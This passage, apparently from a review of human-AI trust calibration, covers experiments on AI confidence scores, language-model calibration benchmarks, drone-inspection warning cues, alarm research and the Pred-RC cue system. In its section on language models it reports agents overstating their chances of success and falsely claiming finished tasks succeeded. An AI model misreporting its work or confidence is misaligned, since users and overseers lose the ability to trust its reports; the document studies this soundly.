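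This calculation assumes that people judge their own accuracy perfectly and know where the switch point lies. Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of moving dot was most common, with advice from AIs that differed in accuracy and discrimination. Better discrimination improved people's decisions, and in some cases the less accurate AI helped more. If the person is only guessing, the advantage of discrimination disappears and the more accurate AI is always better.

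The condition may also explain why earlier interventions based on an AI's confidence had mixed results. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that displayed the confidence score, or that gave users extra time or explained alternative answers when confidence was low. These designs did not account for the possibility that the user was even less likely to be right than the AI. Ma and colleagues instead estimated the user's chance of being right on each case. They fitted a set of rules to a small sample of a person's decisions, let the person correct the rules, and then calculated how often the rules gave the right answer on similar cases. In an experiment where 293 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, designs that compared this estimate with the AI's confidence led to more appropriate trust than designs that used the AI's confidence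 alone, especially when the AI was wrong.

### What people do with miscalibrated confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score and could change their minds. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time on average. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each participant did 10 practice tasks and then 30 tasks without feedback.

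The 126 participants in the first experiment received no information about the AI's calibration and no feedback during practice. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that its scores were too low. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have been more accurate. Most participants thought the scores were appropriate.

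A second experiment with 126 other people added what Li and colleagues call trust calibration support. Participants read a statement that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and during practice they learned which answers were right. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their results barely improved:

| AI's average confidence | Support | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
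|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (too high) | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |
| 60% (too low) | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% (matched) | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 70% (matched) | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |

Here misuse means switching to a wrong recommendation, and disuse means not switching to a correct one. The disuse rates look high partly because Li and colleagues' definition, as worded, includes tasks on which the person had already chosen the AI's correct answer. The differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves.

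Telling people about the overconfidence reduced misuse by about ten percentage points but raised disuse by about seven, so the overall gain in accuracy did not change significantly. Trust in the AI's answers also fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the answers were as accurate as before. Participants seem to have treated a fault in the confidence scores as a fault in the answers. The wording may have contributed, because the statement about overconfidence used the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap in the experiment was 10.

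That experiment changed only the average level of the scores. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues varied whether confidence matched correctness case by case. They call this calibration, but it is closer to discrimination. The 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their answers. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% unaided. The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles (high for correct, low for wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

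Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels. Participants whose first answer was right were more likely to switch to wrong advice when it had a high-confidence label. People also tended to reject correct advice with a low-confidence label. They followed the labels even though these were nearly useless as a guide, fitting only eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label.

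Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. The design also favoured the fitting labels, because they steered people towards the right answer on every puzzle where they appeared. A real AI's confidence would fit only some of the time on every kind of question, so the benefit would be smaller.

Immediate feedback can teach people to correct for confidence scores that are consistently too high or too low. In a later experiment, reported in *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to predict, 50 times in a row, whether an AI's answer was right. The AI was supposedly counting coloured dots, but the colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could judge only from its confidence score. After each trial, they learned whether the AI had been right. Between the first ten trials and the last ten,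 their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. Final accuracy was about the same with unbiased scores (86%).

A fourth group had an AI whose high scores signalled errors. The group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Many people found it much harder to reverse the meaning of a score than to shift it.

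The conditions were favorable because the scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and feedback was complete and immediate. Li and colleagues gave only ten practice tasks, with scores within 15 points of the average, and then stopped the feedback. Users of a real assistant often get less practice with feedback than that.

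An AI's confidence scores can also change how confident people are in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence. People who already overrated themselves but were less confident than the AI became even more overconfident. A cue that prompts users to compare the AI's ability with their own may therefore rely on a self-assessment that the AI has already distorted.

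### How well language models predict their own errors

Language models tend to give too high a number when asked how likely they are to be right. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training with human feedback worsened GPT-4's calibration, possibly because the reward models used in that training give confident answers higher scores.

The most extensive record of calibration on very hard questions comes from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions. At its launch, models scored below 10% and had calibration errors above 80 points. This error is a variant of the ECE that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. In April 2025, Scale AI reported that OpenAI's o1 was right 8% of the time with an average confidence of 93%, giving a calibration error of 83. The newer o3 was right 20% of the time with an average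 confidence of 55%, giving an error of 34.

On the leaderboard in autumn 2026, the most accurate model scored 54.8% with a calibration error of 39. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. Some of the improvement in calibration error since the launch reflects better answers. A model that claimed 94% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of about 86 if it were right 8% of the time, and about 39 if it were right 54.8% of the time.

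Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models got it wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models are wrong in ordinary use. It is still a fair approximation of unfamiliar inputs, where a warning would be most useful.

A model can also decline to answer a question, which works like flagging it. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In the 2025 paper, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) with 54, even though this version dropped questions that had become too easy.

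The most accurate models are not always the best at declining questions they would get wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly two-thirds of the questions it did not get right, a proportion Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. For Gemini 4 Argon the rate is 4%. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but third on net score.

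A low hallucination rate shows that a model holds back most of its potential errors, so h in the formula for flags is high. The rate does not measure f, the share of correct answers the model also holds back, because a declined question leaves no answer to grade. A user who has to do all the declined work needs both numbers.

Several studies measure discrimination directly, and all find that it varies widely between models. Cacioli tested four small open models on factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own words as the confidence score. On one set of questions, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemma 2, the most accurate model, to 0.85 for the base version of Llama 3, the least accurate. Letting the models abstain when confidence was low helped most where confidence was most informative about correctness, regardless of the model's accuracy. For all four models, confidence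 was least informative on science and technology questions. Cacioli revised an earlier version of these results because the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, so small differences between models deserve caution.

Newer results also show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how informative its confidence is. In *System Switch* (2026), five models with accuracies between 54% and 60% had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate had the least informative confidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reported AUROCs of 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. Each model answered only 108 questions, and one made no errors, so the test could not measure whether its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. More accurate models make fewer errors, so developers need more questions to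 find out whether their warnings work.

Models that perform tasks rather than answer questions have the same weakness, with more serious consequences. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration.

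A good estimate before the work starts would let the user choose to do the task themselves, but the evidence that small agents can provide one is weak. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent built on a small Qwen model did household tasks in a text-based simulation and gave its confidence at every step. Across different tasks, its confidence separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.88. Across repeated attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.65, and at the first step it was 0.53, within the range of chance. Counting the agent's steps gave 0.75. The confidence mostly tracked which tasks were hard and was a poor guide to whether a particular attempt was going wrong.

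Training can improve discrimination. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), several sizes of Qwen model reached an AUROC of about 0.75 after extra training. A designer can also train a separate program to predict the errors. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, simple classifiers trained on records of agents' runs detected false claims of success almost as well as larger neural networks, and ran 3,300 times faster than a language model acting as judge. A trained classifier needs examples of past failures, and its warnings must still meet the condition for flags.

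## What form the cue takes: the drone inspection experiments

A program that detects over-trust can alert the user with a picture, a sound or words. Okamura and Yamada compared four forms of cue in their 2020 drone experiment. They set the drone's accuracy themselves, so they did not have to predict its errors, and a cue could fail only because people ignored or misunderstood it.

### The task and the four cues

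Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people aged 20 to 69 through an online crowdsourcing service. They randomly assigned participants to five groups, four with one form of cue each and one without cues. Participants steered the drone in a web browser along a route with 30 checkpoints, 10 of which had potholes. The researchers asked them to inspect 22 checkpoints within eight and a half minutes and told them that the automatic inspection was very reliable but could vary with the weather.

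After three practice checkpoints, participants inspected six in clear weather, which gave them time to get used to a drone that was usually right. Then the thunderstorm began, and participants who kept pressing "Auto" received one of these cues:

- **Warning sign:** a red triangle pointing downwards, a common alerting symbol.
- **Falling tone:** a sound dropping from 400 to 250 hertz. Earlier research by Komatsu and colleagues had suggested that such a sound can convey a machine's low confidence.
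- **Sentence:** a balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea."
- **Cartoon eyes:** an animated picture of the drone with an unhappy face.

The tone played once, and the other cues appeared near the "Auto" button for two seconds. None of them explained what was wrong with the drone.

### What people did in the storm

The storm figures below cover checkpoints 10 to 15. Manual choice is the share of checkpoints that participants inspected by hand.

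| Cue | People | Manual choice, clear | Manual choice, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Warning sign | 18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Falling tone | 22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Sentence | 29 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

In every group with a cue, people chose manual inspection significantly more often in the storm than in clear weather. In the group without a cue, the change was not significant. These results alone do not show that the cues made a difference, because a change can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly from each other. When Okamura and Yamada compared the groups directly, the sentence group chose manual inspection significantly more often than both the group without a cue and the cartoon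 eyes group. No other difference between groups was significant.

*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) cites this work as evidence that verbal cues are more effective than audible and visual ones. The sentence did best on average, but it differed significantly from the eyes and not from the tone or the warning sign. The sign and the eyes produced the same manual rate, 0.37, though the sign group had one person fewer. The differences among the sign, the tone and the eyes are too small to rank them.

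The sentence group also needed fewer cues. The published cue rates for checkpoints 9 to 15 add up to about 2.3 cues per person for the sentence, 3.6 for the tone, 3.7 for the eyes and 4.4 for the sign. In the sentence group, the share of people who received a cue fell from 48% at checkpoint 9 to 7% at checkpoint 15. Okamura and Yamada describe this decline as gradual, but the rate was between 28% and 38% at checkpoints 11 to 14 and dropped sharply only at checkpoint 15. In the eyes group, the rate rose from 53% to 63%.

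### Whether the inspections improved

Okamura and Yamada measured the results of the inspections in two ways. Accuracy is the share of checkpoints where the verdict was correct, whether it came from the person or the drone. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well an inspector separates roads with potholes from roads without them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

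The hit rate is the share of potholes the inspector reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound roads the inspector reports as damaged. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from 50%, in standard deviations of a normal curve. An inspector who reports 80% of the potholes and raises a false alarm on 20% of the sound roads has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. An inspector who reports a pothole on half of the damaged roads and half of the sound ones has a d′ of 0.

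Accuracy alone can mislead here because two-thirds of the checkpoints had no pothole. Someone who always answered "no pothole" would have a d′ of 0 but would be right about 67% of the time, which is more often than the group without a cue was right in the storm.

The sentence group had a d′ of 0.92, significantly higher than the 0.38 of the group without a cue. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, although the sentence group was right 72% of the time and the group without a cue 60%. Over six checkpoints, that is a difference of about 0.7 correct inspections per person, which is hard to distinguish from chance in groups of 18 to 29 people.

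The d′ result is also fragile. Six checkpoints contain about two potholes, so one person's hit rate can usually be only 0, 50% or 100%. Since z is infinite at 0 and 100%, d′ can't be calculated from those rates without adjusting them, and its value depends on the adjustment used.

Some arithmetic with the choices gives better grounds for thinking that performance improved. If the storm success rates of 86% by hand and 50% for the drone applied equally to every group, accuracy would be

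accuracy = manual choice × 0.86 + (1 − manual choice) × 0.50

For the sentence group, this calculation predicts an accuracy of 0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50 = 0.73, and participants achieved 0.72. It predicts 0.58 for the group without a cue, which achieved 0.60, and 0.63 for both the sign and eyes groups, which each achieved 0.62. For the tone group, predicted and observed accuracy were both 0.65. The sentence probably improved accuracy, since it clearly changed what people chose and inspecting by hand was clearly better in the storm, but the direct test was too noisy to confirm this.

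The 86% comes from people who chose to inspect by hand, who may have been better at it than those who preferred the drone. If the sentence had pushed many poor inspectors into working by hand, the group given the sentence should have scored below the prediction. It scored only one point below, but the standard error was four points, so a modest shortfall could have gone undetected. In the test of unaided ability before the second experiment, when everyone had to inspect by hand, people were right 79% of the time in the storm.

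### Why a sentence may work better than a sign

Okamura and Yamada think participants noticed the sign and the eyes, but that this was not enough. They cite research on warnings, according to which a good warning attracts attention, gives people knowledge and enables them to comply. A red triangle attracts attention, but it could also refer to the storm or to the drone's battery or position, and the participant has two seconds to work out which.

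The sentence was the only cue that contained the word "choice", so it referred to the button the person had just pressed. Participants with two buttons who learned that "Auto" was a poor choice had only "Manual" left. The two researchers tentatively suggest that a cue should be noticeable in its surroundings and lead the user towards the next possible action.

The other cues may also have had problems. The tone may have been hard to hear over the thunder and the drone. The eyes were based on research into human-like design, including a study by Waytz and others in which human-like features increased people's trust in an autonomous vehicle. A drone that looks unhappy may make people sympathize with it when the designer wants them to doubt it.

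The experiment did not test the guideline itself, because the sentence differed from the sign in several ways at once. It used words, named the choice and criticised it. Adding a group that saw a sentence such as "Visibility is poor" would have shown whether words are enough or whether the cue has to mention the choice. In chatbot sessions run by Ding and colleagues, users' trust scores rarely changed after a warning that asked them to verify the output, so naming an action did not obviously help there. Trust scores and choices between two buttons are different measures, though, so the two results don't directly conflict.

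Participants may also have simply obeyed the message. A message that criticises a choice during an experiment is close to an instruction, and people could have switched to manual inspection without changing their opinion of the drone. The message was never wrong, so obeying it and reassessing the drone led to the same behaviour. Occasional false cues would separate the two, because people who had reassessed the drone would sometimes reject the advice.

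### Why the indicator was not enough

To explain why some participants ignored the indicator, Okamura and Yamada use a model in which people perceive a change, understand it, predict its consequences and then adapt. These participants may not have got past the first stage, whereas a cue that arrived just after a poor choice would have made the consequence easier to grasp.

The indicator also showed only the drone's reliability. To act on it, people had to remember the success rate for manual inspection from the instructions and compare the two. The sentence gave them the result of that comparison, so it differed from the indicator in content as well as timing. The content seems to have mattered more, because the sign appeared under the same rule as the sentence, and the group that saw it did not differ significantly from the group without a cue.

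Constant displays have helped in other settings. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* reviews several examples, including work by Antifakos and others in which people did better with a memory aid when it showed how uncertain it was. In McGuirl and Sarter's study, updated confidence values helped pilots who were deciding how to respond to icing. Pilots already know what icing does to an aircraft, whereas the drone participants had known their system for a few minutes.

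Okamura's second experiment gives some support to the idea that more time would have helped. People who never received a cue inspected by hand at 46% of checkpoints in their first storm and 63% in their second. Even when people understand an indicator, having to monitor it continually can increase their workload, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

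The results exclude 78 of the 194 participants because they steered the drone away from the route and inspected fewer than 15 checkpoints in the time allowed. The remaining 116 could handle the simulator, and they may have been more attentive than those excluded.

Okamura and Yamada do not report how many people started in each group. If each group began with about 39 people, three-quarters of the sentence group finished but fewer than half of the sign group did. Chance would produce a spread that large only about three times in a hundred. If the program instead assigned each person independently, the starting numbers would have varied too, and the final group sizes would not be unusual. The cues could not have caused anyone to drop out before the storm.

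The time limit gave people some reason to prefer the drone's quicker inspections. If each flight to the next checkpoint took the 10 seconds that the researchers expected, a participant who used the drone at the six clear checkpoints and inspected the other 16 by hand would have needed 520 seconds, 10 more than the limit. Leaving two of those 16 to the drone would have been enough to meet the limit, so the limit alone cannot explain why people without a cue left 78% of their storm inspections to the drone, though some may have wanted a wider margin. Every group had the same limit, so it does not account for the effect of the sentence.

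The article is inconsistent about when cues began, which makes the sign harder to judge. If cues began at the ninth checkpoint, the rates there reflect choices people made before any cue could influence them. The sign group's rate was 78%, compared with 48% to 55% in the other groups, so its members may have relied on the drone more from the start. If cues began at the eighth checkpoint, as the printed algorithm allows, one showing of each cue could already have separated the groups. The sentence group began close to the tone and eyes groups in either case.

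The storm averages leave out checkpoints 7 to 9, where people were still relying on the drone as they had in clear weather. Because a cue always came after a choice, the averages exclude the errors people made before a cue could affect their choices.

In these experiments, the drone's true reliability was known throughout, and the person's advantage in the storm was large. In ordinary use, a persuasive cue will also persuade people when it is wrong. With the dirty lens described earlier, an effective under-trust cue would send careful operators back to a faulty drone, while a red triangle that they ignored would do less harm.

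### Cues during continuous flight

The pothole task gave people time to read, but Okamura's third experiment tested a written cue on people who had to steer at the same time. He asked 36 people to fly the semi-autonomous drone along a course 10 kilometres long and 10.4 metres wide within 15 minutes. They could take over the steering by pressing the left or right cursor key, and the autopilot resumed after 1.5 seconds without a key press. Okamura excluded four people who strayed too far, which left 15 with cues and 17 without.

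The course had three identical stretches, flown in clear weather, then in a storm, then in clear weather again. The autopilot's success rates were 0.93, 0.69 and 0.91. A separate group of 20 people who flew only by hand achieved about 0.80 on each stretch, so people outperformed the autopilot by about 11 percentage points in the storm, compared with 36 in the pothole task.

The cue appeared in front of the drone and read "Choosing AUTO / MANUAL might not be appropriate". Okamura kept the wording indirect so that people would reconsider their choice instead of blindly following the message.

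People with cues flew by hand for 51% of the first clear stretch, 74% of the storm and 48% of the last stretch, and both changes were significant. Without cues the figures were 67%, 69% and 57%, with no significant change. The groups were only five points apart in the storm but further apart in clear weather, when people with cues left more of the flying to the autopilot. Cue rates were also higher in the clear stretches (38% and 30%) than in the storm (10%). In this experiment, the cue mainly worked against under-trust.

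Okamura measured performance as the average distance from the centre of the course:

| Who was flying | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| Person and autopilot, with cues | 2.39 m |
| Autopilot alone | 2.72 m |
| Person alone | 3.06 m |
| Person and autopilot, without cues | 3.51 m |

Without cues, people and the autopilot together did worse on average than either did alone, probably because people often took over at the wrong times. With cues, the two together did better than either alone. The difference between the groups with and without cues was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and an overall test across the groups found no significant difference. The dissertation reports an effect of 2.77 standard deviations, but its test statistic and group sizes imply about 0.9. That is still large, though an estimate from 32 people is imprecise.

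Okamura judged the sentence's effect milder than in the pothole experiments and suggested that reading takes effort during real-time control. If so, a sign or a sound might work better than a sentence, which would reverse the ranking from the first experiment. There was also less over-trust to correct, since people without cues already flew by hand for most of the storm. Okamura used only the sentence in this task, so the effect of the other forms on a busy pilot is unknown.

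In *IEEE Access*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) also reported on a visual search task and a real-time navigation task with the simulated drone. They concluded that triggered cues promote trust calibration more effectively than the traditional approach of keeping the system transparent. The dissertation's experiments made that comparison by testing an indicator with cues against an indicator alone.

All these participants were online volunteers who flew a simulated drone and faced no consequences if they missed a pothole. Yamada's research has since moved towards medicine. According to a 2024 project report published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, his team had run an image-reading experiment with doctors and was preparing trust calibration experiments in screening for developmental disorders.

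## When to give a cue and when to stay silent

In the pothole experiment, nearly every cue was justified. A system in daily use may have hundreds of occasions to give a cue, and some of its cues will be wrong. If it gives too few, people keep relying on it too much or too little, but if it gives too many, it interrupts people whose choices are sound, and they may learn to ignore its cues.

### Showing confidence all the time

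A designer can avoid the question of timing by showing the system's confidence continuously. The main support for this comes from an aviation study, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence update continually. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, judged the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

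The comparison group had only an average, so the result supports giving information about the case at hand instead. A triggered cue can also give such information, though McGuirl and Sarter did not test one. But a display stays on the screen after the pilot has acted, which may be what helped pilots change their response.

An inaccurate aid can be worse than no aid. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches through ice. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the condition, and nine had a command display, which gives the pilot instructions. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with command displays. The drone's sentence, "This choice might not be a good idea", is closer to a command than to a status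 report, so a false cue in that form could be particularly harmful.

People can also make poor use of good confidence information. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave its judgement on every trial and showed how certain it was. Its d′ was 3, which means it would be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. But people working with it did little better than the least efficient models of teamwork predicted, and they combined their judgements with the aid's less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs with each other's. These results suggest that people relied on the aid far less than they should have.

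Fukuchi and Yamada object to continuous cues because people sometimes pay less attention to information that is always there, as the drone operators did with their reliability indicator. They also note that constant cues can be annoying, for instance when a robot speaks them.

### False alarms and fading attention

A trust calibration cue is a kind of alarm, so research on alarms is relevant. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) point out in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* that an alarm's threshold sets the balance between misses and false alarms. A useful measure for the person responding is positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true.

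The share of alerts that are true can be low even when the system is accurate. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists an experiment in which the aid was right 95% of the time but only 40% of its alerts were true. Based on the published rates, the events it looked for occurred in only about one case in twenty.

People also make fewer mistakes about when to rely on a system as they learn. Suppose a detector catches 80% of a user's wrong choices and gives a false cue on 5% of the right ones. If the user chooses wrongly 40% of the time, 100 choices produce 32 justified cues and 3 false ones. If the user improves and chooses wrongly only 5% of the time, 100 choices produce 4 justified cues and almost 5 false ones. The share of justified cues falls from 91% to 46% even though the detector has not changed, so a user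 who has learned from the cues has more reason to doubt them.

Following trust cues may still be worthwhile even when most of them are false. For a drone operator who is right 80% of the time by hand, obeying a justified over-trust cue in a storm raises the chance of a correct inspection by 30 percentage points, and obeying a false one in clear weather lowers it by 10. Obeying every cue is therefore better than ignoring every cue as long as more than a quarter of them are justified. This comparison leaves out the time each cue takes, which can matter more than accuracy to someone with other work.

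Rein and colleagues collected 34 comparisons, from 12 studies, of people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. They reported each result as an effect size, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, which was positive when the aid helped. In one flight study, by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, two aids were each right 60% of the time. One caught every event but raised a false alarm 80% of the time when nothing was wrong, and its effect sizes were −2.2 and −2.4. The other never raised a false alarm but caught only 20% of events, and its effect sizes were −1.0 and +0.4.

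Across the whole collection, however, the harm from false alarms is much less clear. Aids with higher false alarm rates tended to help less, but this pattern reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four data points. Positive predictive value was not reliably related to the benefit.

Complaints about false alarms are common. Rein and colleagues assessed Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft are likely to come too close. Controllers generally believed it produced too many false or nuisance alerts, and there was concern that putting it on the main radar display would distract them.

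There is some evidence that people respond more to rarer messages. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people assessed risks with help from an algorithm. Some received advice every time, and others only about a third of the time, when it was likely to help them most. The people who received selective advice responded to it more. This may be because the advice was rarer or because it was more useful, and the comparison does not separate the two. Because the study compared groups, it also does not show whether one person's response fades as warnings accumulate. Constant advice also made people's assessments more like the algorithm's, so that they almost completely lost the features that had distinguished human judgement.

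### The reliability below which an aid does harm

Wickens and Dixon proposed a minimum reliability for an automated aid in a 2007 review of 16 studies. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2 by whether performance was significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77). Below that point, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than help it.

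Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with their own selection of studies, using effect sizes instead of scores. Their line was

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which reaches zero at a reliability of 0.65. The confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, so the threshold could be almost anywhere between a very poor aid and a fairly good one. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effect size.

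Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, the data contain no crossing point. In all nine comparisons where the aid did harm, people were doing the aided task alongside a more important one. In all 19 comparisons where the aided task was the only one, the aid helped, including in an experiment where it was right 67% of the time. People with no other task can check the aid's output, which may be why even a mediocre aid helped them.

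A single threshold is also unlikely to work for everyone, because the value of an aid depends on how well the person would do alone. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, aids that are more reliable than the person improve the total result. As reliability falls, people depend on the aid less, but below about 0.75 they may keep depending on it even when they would do better without it.

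The reliability figure depends on what the evaluator counts. Conflict Probe scored above 0.72 when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for the many aircraft pairs it correctly did not flag, and below 0.39 when they didn't. The same problem would affect a detector of misplaced trust. For the user who chooses wrongly 5% of the time, the detector in the earlier example is right about 94% of the time, though more than half of its cues are false.

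### Predicting the effect of a cue

Fukuchi and Yamada designed a system called Predictive Reliance Calibrator, or Pred-RC, to give a cue only if the cue is likely to help. The two-in-three rule from the pothole experiment looks at past choices. Pred-RC instead predicts the user's next choice, both with and without a cue:

1. It estimates p, the AI's probability of success on the current task.
2. It predicts r₀, the probability that the user will delegate the task to the AI without a cue.
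3. It predicts r₁, the probability that the user will delegate the task after seeing the cue.
4. It calculates how far each prediction lies from p.
5. It gives the cue if the cue narrows the gap by more than a set threshold:

|r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p| > threshold

In one case from the Pred-RC experiment, the AI's success probability was 85.4%. The model predicted that the user would delegate with a probability of 34.9% without the cue and 65.7% with it. The cue would therefore narrow the gap between the success and delegation probabilities by 30.8 percentage points, from 50.5 to 19.7. Pred-RC gave the cue, and the participant chose the AI, which was right.

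The inequality printed in the article points the other way, so that the system gives a cue when the gain is smaller than the threshold. But Fukuchi and Yamada explain that with a threshold of zero, the system omits a cue only when silence is predicted to be better, and that with a higher threshold it omits more cues. Only the version above fits that explanation.

The cue is the AI's confidence in its answer to the current task, so it can raise or lower reliance. Fukuchi and Yamada chose confidence over the estimated success probability because it calibrated reliance better in a pilot experiment. The estimated success probabilities were mostly near 0% or 100%, while confidence was spread more evenly. In the case above, the participant saw a confidence of 63%, well below the estimated 85.4% chance of success, but it was enough.

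Closing the gap between the delegation rate and p does not always give the best results. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of reading an image correctly and the user delegates such images 60% of the time. The gap is zero, so Pred-RC gives no cue. Participants in the experiment were right 84.4% of the time when they did the task themselves. A user with that accuracy would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.844, or about 70%, of these images, and would do better by never delegating them. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that Pred-RC ignores the user's own ability. Two participants said they used the AI when they were unsure of their own answers, a sensible reason that the system cannot take into account.

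### The test with distorted text

The experiment used CAPTCHAs, images of distorted characters that websites use to tell people from programs. For each of 60 images, participants chose whether to type the characters themselves or leave it to the AI. They could see the AI's answer but not edit it. The researchers had trained the AI on only two of the four sets of images. It read 90.0% of the images correctly in one set, 59.8% in another and none in the other two. The researchers mixed the sets so that the AI was right half the time overall.

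To train the model that predicts delegation, Fukuchi and Yamada first collected data from 151 people, who received cues at random on anywhere from none to all of the images. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies most language models. Its input includes the earlier images, the cues the person saw, who did each task, and whether the person's own answers agreed with the AI's. In tests on people left out of its training data, it correctly predicted 81.6% of their choices between delegating to the AI and doing the task themselves.

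Another 52 people then did the task with Pred-RC deciding when to show the cue. Fukuchi and Yamada varied the threshold to produce different numbers of cues and measured results with an F-score, which was high when people delegated the images the AI could read and read the others themselves. As the number of cues fell, the F-score dropped with random timing but stayed roughly level with Pred-RC, and the difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.007).

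The figures for random timing came from the earlier 151 participants. Fukuchi and Yamada did not assign participants to the two methods at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the difference in results. They also did not compare Pred-RC with the two-in-three rule, so it remains unclear whether predicting reliance works better than counting wrong choices.

The participant who received the cue in the case above had a bad start:

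| Image | AI's answer | Cue | Participant chose | Sound choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | None | AI | No |
| 2 | Wrong | None | AI | No |
| 3 | Wrong | None | AI | No |
| 4 | Wrong | None | Self | Yes |
| 5 | Right | None | Self | No |
| 6 | Right | 63% confidence | AI | Yes |

Fukuchi and Yamada had set a target of cues on 20% of images for this person. That required a high threshold, so the participant got no warning during the first three failures. At the fifth image, the prediction itself was wrong. The model predicted a 95.6% chance of delegation without a cue and 96.2% with one, although the participant had just seen the AI fail repeatedly. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model had learned to associate the image's blue background with delegation, because the AI did well on blue images and people tended to notice. The misprinted inequality could not have produced silence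 at the fifth image and a cue at the sixth with the same threshold, because the predicted gain was far larger at the sixth.

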